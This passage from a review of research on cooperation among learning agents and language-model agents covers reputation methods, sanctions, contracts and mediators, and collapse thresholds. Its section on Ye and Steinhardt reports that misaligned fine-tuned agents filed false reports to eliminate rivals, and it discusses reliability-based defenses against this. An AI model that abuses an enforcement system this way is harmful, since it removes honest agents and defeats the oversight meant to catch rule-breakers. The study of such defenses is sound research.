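The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of an agent's payoff counts regardless of its reputation. Suppose β is one half, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 1.3 while the cooperator loses 0.3. A defector with four cooperating neighbours receives 5.2, but if its reputation is 0, it learns as if it had received 2.6. A cooperator with the same neighbours and a reputation of 1 learns from its full payoff of 4.

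To learn how to rate its neighbours, an agent rates them, lets them update their policies using the altered rewards, and plays with them again. It compares what it now earns from each neighbour with what it earns from the average neighbour, and training adjusts its ratings to improve these results. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defector earns 1 from each cooperator and −0.3 from the defector, which is 0.975 below the average. If the agent itself defects, it earns 1.3 from each cooperator and 0 from the defector, again 0.975 below the average. Either way, the agent earns least from the defector, although nobody has told it that defection is bad. The differences always add up to zero over all four neighbours, as they do in the formula printed in the paper, so the comparison works only if training treats each neighbour separately.

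Another term discourages an agent from rating a neighbour differently than others do. A little of this pressure to agree helped cooperation, but too much could harm it.

The agents learned to give defectors reputations below 0.1. With payoffs like those in the example, 98 percent of moves were cooperative by the end of training. When agents could see reputations but learned only from their ordinary payoffs, none cooperated. In a milder dilemma, where an agent gained 1.1 by exploiting a cooperator and lost 0.1 by being exploited, agents that could see reputations reached 95 percent cooperation without any other change. Under stronger temptation, cooperation depended on training that gave agents an incentive to maintain a good reputation. A developer who wanted an agent to exploit others could leave out that incentive.

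*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness in the formula, which is that it multiplies losses as well as gains. When a defector exploits a cooperator, the cooperator learns from the full loss if its reputation is good and from a smaller loss if its reputation is bad. Good reputations therefore discourage cooperation in the encounters where cooperators are most likely to give up.

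The COOPER method leaves the game's payoffs unchanged. Each of ten agents keeps a rating of every other agent. Before a game, an agent takes in the ratings that its neighbours in a social network pass on, and afterwards it revises its partner's rating based on their last two encounters. The agent chooses its moves partly by these ratings, so training it to earn more also trains the rule that produces them. It learns to rate another agent badly if this helps it choose more profitable moves. The only other influence on the ratings is a term that pulls them towards the neighbours' average.

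COOPER agents learned to cooperate with each other in several kinds of network. They cooperated much less without gossip. Cooperation did not emerge without ratings based on direct experience, because the opinions the agents passed on then had no basis.

However, the ratings did not necessarily identify exploiters. In a network where everyone was connected, agents tended to alternate between cooperating with a partner and defecting against it. Song and colleagues also tested a COOPER agent among defectors programmed to cooperate with any partner whose reputation was high enough. Its cooperation spread to the whole group, but the test does not show how the method performs against agents that always defect.

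### Language models and the choice of sanctions

Language models can use sanctions without any training in the game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. One group had no sanctions. In the other, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

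If all seven agents were in one group, a contributor got back only 0.23 of each token it gave. The agents saw what everyone had done in recent rounds, but their labels changed every round, so none could retaliate against a particular agent later. The prompt did not tell the models what to aim for.

The models followed four patterns. Free riders in the table are agents that contributed at most 5 tokens, as a share of all decisions.

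| Model | Average contribution | Choice of sanctioning group | Free riders | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | Unstable |
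| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | No change |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | Increasingly defecting |

The first four are ordinary language models, and the others are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Every reasoning model contributed less on average than any of the ordinary ones. In its explanations, o1-mini often wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, and those for the other models come from five.

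In the human experiment that this one is based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end 93 percent of them were choosing the sanctioning group. They punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. In this game, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment takes three tokens from the target for each token the punisher spends.

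The results therefore provide little evidence about whether sanctions caused the cooperation. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than most models even though it chose the sanctioning group only 59 percent of the time, while o3-mini at medium effort always chose that group but contributed only about half its tokens. The main experiment also had no version without a sanctioning group for comparison.

The difference between cooperative ordinary models and selfish reasoning models is less clear among newer models. The models that defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round dilemmas included Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, and Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off. But those models were told to maximise their own points and could not use sanctions, so they might behave differently in the game with two groups.

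### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues went on to test what would make such models cooperate. They used four games:

- a Prisoner's Dilemma
- a three-player public goods game
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price, and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price also gets a bonus of 2 dollars, and the other pays a penalty of 2 dollars. Both do well by naming 5, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other, and repeating this reasoning leads both to name 2.

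The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players got new partners every round and saw each partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also saw the histories of the partner's earlier partners, which can show whether a past defection was retaliation against an exploiter.

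Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan everybody knows in advance. For example, a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. In the version used here, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 3. If the partner delegates, a player who also delegates gets 2, while one who refuses and defects gets only 1, because the mediator then defects for the partner. Delegating therefore lets a player offer to cooperate without risking exploitation.

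Contracts commit players to payments that depend on what they do. If a player who exploits a cooperator has to pay the victim 2, the exploiter earns 1 instead of 3, and the victim gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the partner does.

The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts. Each player proposed one, and the players voted on which to use. Players could still decline to delegate to the mediator or to sign the contract.

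The six models played in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more than average made up a growing share of the population.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
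|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best, partly because one good proposal could be enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval between 70 and 90 percent of the time. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the others did. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, lowered the average for mediation because they did not consistently delegate even to a well-designed mediator.

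Reputation sustained much less cooperation than repetition, although both can sustain it in theory. When partners changed every round, the models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Giving the models fuller histories lowered cooperation, and so did showing them more past rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

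Without repetition, mediation or contracts, selection for high payoffs drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and left the remaining models with slightly lower payoffs. With one of these mechanisms in place, selection removed models that defected or made mistakes, and cooperation became almost complete. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at first but the second-lowest by the end, probably because it had earned much of its payoff from weaker models that then disappeared.

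Capable models that kept meeting the same partners reached 99 percent of the possible gain from cooperation without punishment, mediators or contracts, which counts against the strongest form of the view. The case for these mechanisms is stronger when partners change or the population includes models that play badly. Selection in this study also chose only among six existing models, so it could not produce an exploiter built to defeat a particular mechanism.

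Cooperation under a contract isn't always fair. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Differences in how the models tend to behave may explain part of this gap, but the gap was possible only because contracts move payoffs from one player to another. The experiment enforced every contract automatically and at no cost, and every mediator did what it had announced. Outside an experiment, someone has to provide that enforcement, and agents may try to exploit it.

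### When exploiters use the enforcement system

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when enforcement relies on agents reporting each other. They simulated three settings, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and any agent could report another for breaking them. Under the simplest system, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the simulation.

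Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned. In one version, the researchers had fine-tuned them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave badly in general. The other half had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In other versions, the researchers prompted the misaligned agents to win at all costs, and some of these prompts also suggested abusing the reports.

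The fine-tuned misaligned agents broke the rules more often than the others, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed false reports against competitors. Some wrote in their reasoning that they did this to eliminate rivals, although nobody had trained or told them to. In these two settings, agents that followed the rules disappeared nearly as fast as agents that broke them, so the system barely enforced the rules anymore.

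At the lake, the same misaligned agents mostly filed accurate reports. Honest and dishonest competitors both take customers, but only competitors that overfish deplete the shared stock, so at the lake these agents had a selfish reason to report the real offenders. Agents prompted to win at all costs instead filed so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

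One way to deal with false reports is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a small language model for this, since a large one would cost too much to run on every report. Checking helped, but false accusers could try again without penalty. Ye and Steinhardt then removed any agent whose report failed the check. This stopped persistent abusers but also removed honest agents that made a mistake or whose accurate reports the small model wrongly rejected.

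Their better systems keep an estimate of each agent's reliability as a reporter. If v of an agent's reports have proved valid and f have proved false, its reliability is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the reporter's reliability is added to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the system checks the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a record of false reports needs others to support its accusation.

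An agent can still get around this by mixing true and false reports. As long as it files two valid reports for each false one, its reliability stays at 2/3 or above. The final version therefore makes each false report count more than the last. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on, which changes the formula to

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2)

After one false report, a new agent's reliability drops to 1/3, and it needs six valid reports to get back to 2/3. After two false reports it needs 18 valid ones in total, and after three it needs 36. Out of 300 reports, an agent can file 100 false ones and keep its reliability at 2/3 under the simpler formula, but only nine under the escalating one.

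The next table shows how well each system singled out agents that broke the rules. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The first three columns are for fine-tuned misaligned agents. The last column gives each system's worst result across all 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
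|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability estimates | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and usually needed less checking than a system that examined every report. Removing false accusers worked better against agents whose prompts openly encouraged abuse, because these agents filed so many false reports that they were soon removed, but it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots. A designer who doesn't know what kind of exploiter to expect therefore has good reason to prefer escalating penalties.

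Under this repair, a false report lowers the influence of the agent that filed it but never removes that agent, so the system still depends on other agents to report its violations. Ye and Steinhardt did not test whether an exploiter could learn to deceive the small model that checks the reports. Their mathematical analysis covers agents that file a steady proportion of false reports, or that try to file as many as possible without losing their standing, but not groups that coordinate their accusations. The scores measure whether a system removes the right agents, not whether the threat of removal leads the remaining agents to break fewer rules.

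## Does cooperation fail gradually or suddenly as exploiters multiply?

Agents can restrain a few exploiters by retaliating, leaving or reporting them. The operator of a system with many agents also needs to know what happens as exploiters become more common. If each new exploiter does about the same harm, the operator can watch cooperation decline and step in. If a small rise in the number of exploiters instead causes a large fall in cooperation (a threshold effect), the system may look healthy until shortly before it fails.

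Cooperation can fail suddenly if the game's payoffs drop sharply once too few agents cooperate, if many agents' rules make them stop cooperating at the same level of defection, or if the share of exploiters determines whether the others learn to cooperate more or less. Few experiments vary only the number of exploiters. The most thorough one found that cooperation collapsed suddenly with strategies written by two language models but not with strategies written by a third.

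### Thresholds in the payoffs

A Schelling diagram shows whether a game's payoffs contain a threshold. It plots what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting, for each number of other players who cooperate. The table gives these values for two four-player games that Willis and colleagues use. One is the public goods game, with contributions doubled. The other is a collective-risk game in which each defector keeps 1 unit and every player receives 2 units if at least half of the group cooperates.

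| Other players who cooperate | Public goods: cooperate | Public goods: defect | Collective risk: cooperate | Collective risk: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

In the public goods game, defecting always earns half a unit more than cooperating, and each extra defector lowers the group's total by one unit, so the payoffs have no threshold. In the collective-risk game, the first two defectors raise the group's total from 8 to 9 and then to 10, because the group needs only two cooperators. A third defector cuts the total to 3.

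Such a diagram is harder to draw when agents move around a map for hundreds of steps, because no single move counts as cooperating. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore classed whole policies as cooperating or defecting. They put trained agents of both kinds together in different numbers and plotted the average reward of each kind, in one game about cleaning a river and another about harvesting apples that regrow. The diagrams show what one more cooperator or defector would earn if the others kept to their policies, but not how the others would respond.

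A shared resource can have a collapse threshold even when the game's rules don't set one. In Willis and colleagues' resource game, each round a cooperator takes half of its equal share of the stock and a defector takes its whole share. What remains then regrows. If a fixed share x of the players cooperates, their equations imply that the stock settles at (3x − 2)/x² of its full size, as long as x is above two thirds. The stock stays full if everyone cooperates, and settles at 86 percent with 90 percent cooperators, 63 percent with 80 percent, and 20 percent with 70 percent. At two thirds or below, it shrinks towards nothing. The decline is continuous, but it gets steeper as the share of cooperators falls towards two thirds.

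Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested how much damage a single exploiter can do to such a resource. Four language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution for up to 12 rounds, and talked before deciding in each round. In some runs, one agent followed an uncooperative plan, such as taking as much as possible, making false promises or threatening the others. The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted on average.

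| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The researchers report that cooperative groups always survive, while one uncooperative agent can cause collapse within one to seven rounds. Only the two GPT models showed such a sharp contrast, and even then GPT-5-mini's groups survived all 12 rounds in a fifth of the runs with an exploiter. The other models often exhausted the resource without one. Groups collapsed fastest when the exploiter was openly greedy or grabbed resources early, and took longer to collapse when it used deception.

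The arithmetic of the fishery explains much of this speed. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round. The cooperative GPT agents took 10 units each. If three agents keep taking 10 and a fourth takes 20, they leave 50, which doubles back to 100, so the fish last indefinitely. If the fourth takes 25, as in one of the plans that Kulshreshtha and colleagues print, the stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth round, even if the other three don't change their behaviour. The experiment compared groups with no exploiter and groups with one, so it can't show whether a second or third would have made much difference.

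### When one missed payment is enough

If a group aims to contribute exactly the threshold amount, any shortfall makes it fail. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability p. Each agent's equal share of the target was 20 units, or 2 per round.

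Suppose p is 0.9 and one agent skips only its last contribution, so the pool ends at 118. Each of the other five then expects to keep 2 units instead of 20. The agent that skipped expects to keep 2.2 units, which is also far less than if it had contributed.

This is close to what happened when the researchers mixed models. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents contributed almost exactly their equal shares and always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups reached the target. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 agents could still reach it after the same replacement because they contributed more than they needed to. Groups of one Grok agent and five Qwen agents succeeded in most games, since the Grok agent often contributed nearly everything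 it had. Contributing too much is wasteful in a group that would have succeeded anyway, but it lets a group tolerate more exploiters before it fails.

Other agents could also make up for a true exploiter, up to a point. If one agent contributes nothing, the other five have to contribute 24 units each. If two contribute nothing, the rest have to contribute 30 each, and if three do, the rest have to contribute all 40. With p at 0.9, an agent that contributes nothing while the group fails expects to keep 4 units, so contributing is worthwhile only up to 36. Cooperation is therefore still worthwhile with two exploiters but not with three. If the cooperators will contribute only an equal share of 20, a single exploiter makes the group fail. The threshold therefore depends on the cooperators' policy as well as the payoffs.

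### Thresholds in the agents' rules

Conditional cooperation can create a threshold even in a game whose payoffs have none. Suppose that, in a group of ten agents, everyone except the exploiters cooperates in the first round and continues only if at least five others cooperated in the previous round. With four exploiters, each of the six cooperators sees five others cooperate, so cooperation lasts. With five exploiters, each of the five cooperators sees only four others cooperate, so they all stop after the first round.

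The collapse is complete because every agent has the same limit. Suppose instead that seven of the ten agents need only one other cooperator to keep cooperating, and the remaining three need four, six and eight. If exploiters replace agents from the group of seven, cooperation declines in steps.

| Exploiters | Lasting cooperators, same limit | Lasting cooperators, varied limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
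| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The group with varied limits loses cooperators earlier but has no single point at which cooperation collapses. Varied limits don't always prevent a collapse, though. If the ten agents need 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 other cooperators, all ten cooperate. If an exploiter then replaces the agent that needs nobody, the agent that needs nine stops, which makes the agent that needs eight stop, and so on until nobody cooperates. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such chain reactions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Cooperation declines gradually only if there are gaps between the limits, so that one agent's withdrawal does not always trigger the next.

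### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues varied the share of selfish strategies from none to all in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for every game. Prompts for collective strategies used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and prompts for selfish ones used words such as "self-interested" and "opportunistic". For each mixture, the researchers drew 200 random groups from one model's strategies. They scored welfare from 0, the lowest total payoff the game allows, to 1, the highest.

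In the public goods game, the welfare score equals the share of cooperative moves. Welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of collective strategies was around 40 percent. It would have fallen in a straight line as the selfish share grew if collective strategies had always cooperated and selfish ones never had. In GPT's groups with a selfish majority, nearly every agent defected in every round. Gemini's groups kept good welfare even when all their strategies were selfish.

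To explain these differences, the researchers tested every strategy on all 5,461 histories that its opponents could produce in a four-player game of up to seven rounds. They call the record of its responses a behavioural fingerprint. On average, Claude's and GPT's collective strategies were fairly close to a simple rule: cooperate if at least one of three opponents did so in the previous round. One in three is 33 percent, which is close to the 40 percent at which their groups collapsed. Willis and colleagues treat this as weak support for a link between the rule and the collapse, because the match is loose and rests on two summary dimensions that capture about 70 percent of the variation between strategies.

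Gemini's collective strategies were closest to a much stricter rule, under which an agent cooperates only if all three opponents did. Cooperation in its groups held up anyway because its selfish strategies were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, and they kept cooperating more often until the last round. So the share of strategies with a selfish prompt is not the same as the share of exploiters, and part of the difference between the models comes from how each one interpreted the word "selfish".

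The code that Willis and colleagues print for the most typical strategies shows that agents can withdraw cooperation abruptly or in steps. GPT's typical collective strategy cooperates if at least half of the group, including itself, cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. Claude's always cooperates if at least half of its opponents did. Below half, it cooperates with probability 0.7 if at least a quarter did, 0.4 if at least a tenth did, and 0.25 otherwise. The next table shows what these two rules imply for a very large group in which all collective agents use the same rule and all selfish agents always defect.

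| Collective agents | Cooperating in the long run, GPT's rule | Cooperating in the long run, Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 49% | 0% | 34% |
| 40% | 0% | 28% |
| 35% | 0% | 14% |
| 20% | 0% | 5% |

The experiment mixed many different strategies from each model, so the collapse near 40 percent reflects the limits of many strategies rather than a single coded limit. But those limits were close enough together that Claude's and GPT's groups failed within a small range.

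The other games also have thresholds. In the collective-risk game, welfare is highest when exactly half of the agents cooperate. Claude's groups did well with about 40 percent collective strategies, while GPT's needed about 45 percent and Gemini's about 50 percent. Below these levels, larger groups deteriorated faster. A model's robustness in small groups is also a poor guide to its robustness in large ones. In the resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 they reached only half of the possible welfare even when all of them were collective.

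### Persistent defectors among 104 agents

Agents that know who exploited them can withdraw from those exploiters alone. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) placed 104 language-model agents in a network where each had about six neighbours. In each of five rounds, every agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma against each neighbour, choosing a separate move for each. The prompt identified the neighbour and listed the pair's last three games. In some runs, the researchers told five of the agents to exploit others and never forgive. These agents always defected in the example games printed in the paper.

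The share of cooperative moves fell from 0.954 without the five defectors to 0.830 with them for GPT-5.5, and from 0.779 to 0.654 for GLM-4.7. The defectors are 5 percent of the population, and their own moves account for part of each drop of about 12 percentage points. They make 4.8 percent of all moves, and because they defect in those moves instead of cooperating at the usual rate, GPT-5.5's figure falls by 0.046. The other 99 agents account for the remaining 0.078.

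A rough calculation divides that remainder further. Moves by the other agents against a defector make up about 4.8 percent of all moves. If these agents cooperate in the first round and then retaliate for four, as in most of the example games, this lowers the total by about 0.037. That leaves about 0.04 from ordinary agents cooperating less with each other. By this estimate, their cooperation rate with each other fell from about 95 to 91 percent.

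The agents' memory may explain how the harm spread. After each round, an ordinary agent rewrote a two-sentence note on whether cooperation or defection felt safer, and this note became part of the prompt for all of its games. In several of the printed notes, agents called cooperation unsafe after defections by a single neighbour. Such a general conclusion could make an agent more suspicious of neighbours who had always cooperated.

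Five defectors did not make cooperation collapse in this population, and most of it survived. Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of defectors in this game, and ten or twenty might have had a different effect. They did vary the number of extreme agents in a simulated financial crisis, where these agents urged others to withdraw their savings and spread rumours. Ordinary agents' answers on seven-point scales moved by an average of 2.79 points with one extreme agent, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten.

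The experiment can't separate the first agitator's influence from the effect of the discussion itself. It compared the results with answers the agents gave before any interaction, and it had no run in which they discussed the crisis without an extreme agent. So although the result looks like an extreme threshold effect, in which the first agitator does nearly all the damage, discussion alone may explain some of it. Persuading others to panic is also different from exploiting them in a game.

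### Thresholds in what agents learn

The share of exploiters can also determine the direction in which an agent's policy changes. The two calculations below illustrate this by applying published formulas to invented populations. They are not experimental results.

The first concerns forgiveness. Take a learner that cooperates half the time whatever its partner does, with a benefit b of 1 and a cost c of 1/2. Its partners either always defect or play tit-for-tat. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, this learner's gradient for forgiveness is (b·r − c)(1 − y), where r is the partner's degree of reciprocity and y is how often the partner cooperates. An always-defect partner contributes (0 − 1/2)(1 − 0) = −1/2. A tit-for-tat partner contributes (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/2) = 1/4. If a share m of the partners are exploiters, the average is

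(1 − m)/4 − m/2 = 1/4 − 3m/4

The learner therefore becomes more forgiving if exploiters make up less than a third of its partners, and less forgiving if they make up more. The incentive to forgive changes smoothly, from +0.025 with 30 percent exploiters to −0.02 with 36 percent. But because it changes sign, the same learner can become more forgiving in one population and less forgiving in a similar one.

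The probability of returning cooperation has no such threshold here. Its gradient is (b·r − c)·y, which is zero against an always-defect partner and 1/4 against tit-for-tat, so the probability rises unless every partner is an exploiter. When more than a third of partners are exploiters, the learner's next step is away from forgiveness and towards tit-for-tat rather than towards defecting against everyone. The calculation covers only that step, and when all agents learn at once, their partners change too.

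Partner choice can produce a stranger pattern, in which cooperation pays only when exploiters are neither too rare nor too common. In Russell and colleagues' model of Out-for-Tat without retaliation, cooperating gains an agent b·Var − 2c over two rounds, where Var is the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating. Suppose a share m of the population almost never cooperates and the rest almost always do, so that the variance is close to m(1 − m). With b = 10 and c = 1, cooperating pays if

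10·m(1 − m) > 2

This holds when exploiters make up between about 28 and 72 percent of the population. If m is the share of exploiters, cooperating in the first round helps an agent only if its partner also cooperates, which has probability 1 − m, and a replacement would have defected, which has probability m. The product, m(1 − m), is small when exploiters are either rare or common, so there are two limits. When exploiters are rare, an agent that loses its partner will probably find another cooperator, so it risks little by defecting. When they are common, it seldom has a cooperative partner to keep.

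In this model, adding exploiters to a very cooperative population can therefore make cooperation more rewarding. The range is for a game with two rounds, and with three it widens to at least 18 to 82 percent. Agents that can also retaliate have a further reason to cooperate, which the formula leaves out. Below the lower limit, cooperation doesn't vanish at once, because agents with nearly fixed habits learn very slowly in this model.

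### Imitation in small and large groups

A population can also drift towards a threshold because people copy whoever earns more. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and either a collective or a selfish prompt. In every generation, the users' strategies played four games in random groups. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The table shows the average results after 2,000 generations.

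| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game with groups of 64, imitation reduced the share of collective strategies to 11 percent, far below the 40 percent at which cooperation collapses in Claude's and GPT's groups. Selfish users earned more than collective users in the same group, so others copied them until too few collective strategies remained to sustain cooperation.

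Small groups resist this because their composition varies more. If 40 percent of users choose a collective prompt, a collective user in a group of four has three collective partners about 6 percent of the time. Such groups do well, and others copy their members. A group of 64 practically never consists entirely of collective users. Willis and colleagues repeated the simulation with stronger and weaker pressure to copy high earners. In the public goods game, small groups did better at every setting, with welfare ranging from 49 to 71 percent in groups of four and from 1 to 19 percent in groups of 64.

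Huynh and colleagues found that which model spreads by imitation also depends on whom agents compare themselves with. Within one group, the agent that contributes least always keeps the most, whether or not the group reaches its target. Imitation therefore favoured Qwen, the model that skipped its last contribution, when the whole population was a single group of six. At a risk of 0.9, groups reached the target in 47 percent of games after this selection, compared with 76 percent if each population used one model chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

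### Whether lost cooperation comes back

Removing the exploiters doesn't necessarily restore cooperation. In the example of ten agents that each need five other cooperators, cooperation vanishes with the fifth exploiter. If conditional cooperators then replace all five exploiters, the group could sustain full cooperation, but still nobody cooperates, because each agent sees that nobody else did. At least six agents would have to start cooperating again in the same round.

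Whether a group recovers from complete defection depends on how its agents respond to it. GPT's typical collective strategy defects until at least half of the group cooperates again, so a group that uses only this strategy never recovers. Claude's typical strategy cooperates a quarter of the time even after a round in which everyone defected. In a large group of such agents, about a quarter cooperate in the next round, which leads most of them to cooperate soon afterwards, and within a few rounds all of them do. However, a persistent exploiter can benefit from these renewed attempts to cooperate.

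Experiments give mixed evidence on whether groups recover. In Chen and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap between populations with and without defectors persisted through all five rounds, but the defectors remained throughout. In a simulated election, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents at first moved almost as far towards the extreme agents' opinions as other models did, then moved most of the way back. Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient learners recovered from small disturbances if their learning rates differed, but never if the rates were equal.

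*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines recovery when defection also damages the environment. Two learning agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1. If either defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing for an average of 20 rounds, whatever they do. Agents that care about the future therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with a cooperator. With a defector, cooperating loses them 1 point and gains them nothing, because the environment will degrade anyway.

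Without exploration, whether agents learn to cooperate depends on how often they cooperate at the start. In the paper's equations, two identical agents with a discount factor of 0.9 both learn to cooperate if they start above about 48 percent cooperation, and both learn to defect if they start below it. If a disturbance pushes cooperative agents below this threshold, they defect permanently, even though mutual cooperation would still earn them far more.

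Geng and colleagues then reward the agents for keeping their choices somewhat random, and η sets the weight of this reward. When η is 0.5, two defectors still cooperate only about 13 percent of the time and remain stuck in mutual defection. When η is 1.5, mutual defection is no longer stable, because each agent tries cooperation often enough to make it more valuable to the other. Both then cooperate more until they cross the dividing line, and every starting policy that the researchers consider leads to cooperation. When η is 5.5, the agents' choices are so random that they end up cooperating only about half the time.

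Exploration thus rescued cooperation here, but it undermined cooperation among the 900 agents that shared one network in Weng and Lee's study. The results may differ partly because Geng and colleagues' agents learn separately and estimate the value of each action accurately, so trying cooperation gives them reliable information. Their model also assumes that both agents can learn. An exploiter that always defected would degrade the environment again after every recovery, and the other agent would gain nothing by cooperating.

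## Does learned retaliation work with partners from another training run?

An agent that learns to retaliate learns what defection looks like among its training partners, how long to punish it and what ends the punishment. Agents from another run may have learned all of this differently. Experiments suggest that learned cooperation often breaks down between agents trained in separate runs. However, many of these experiments use games with a shared goal, and others measure how much agents earn but not how they retaliate.

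### How two reciprocators can end up fighting

Two runs of the same algorithm start from different random policies and try different actions, so they can reach different equilibria of the same game. Training doesn't reward an agent for behaving in a way that agents from other runs could interpret.

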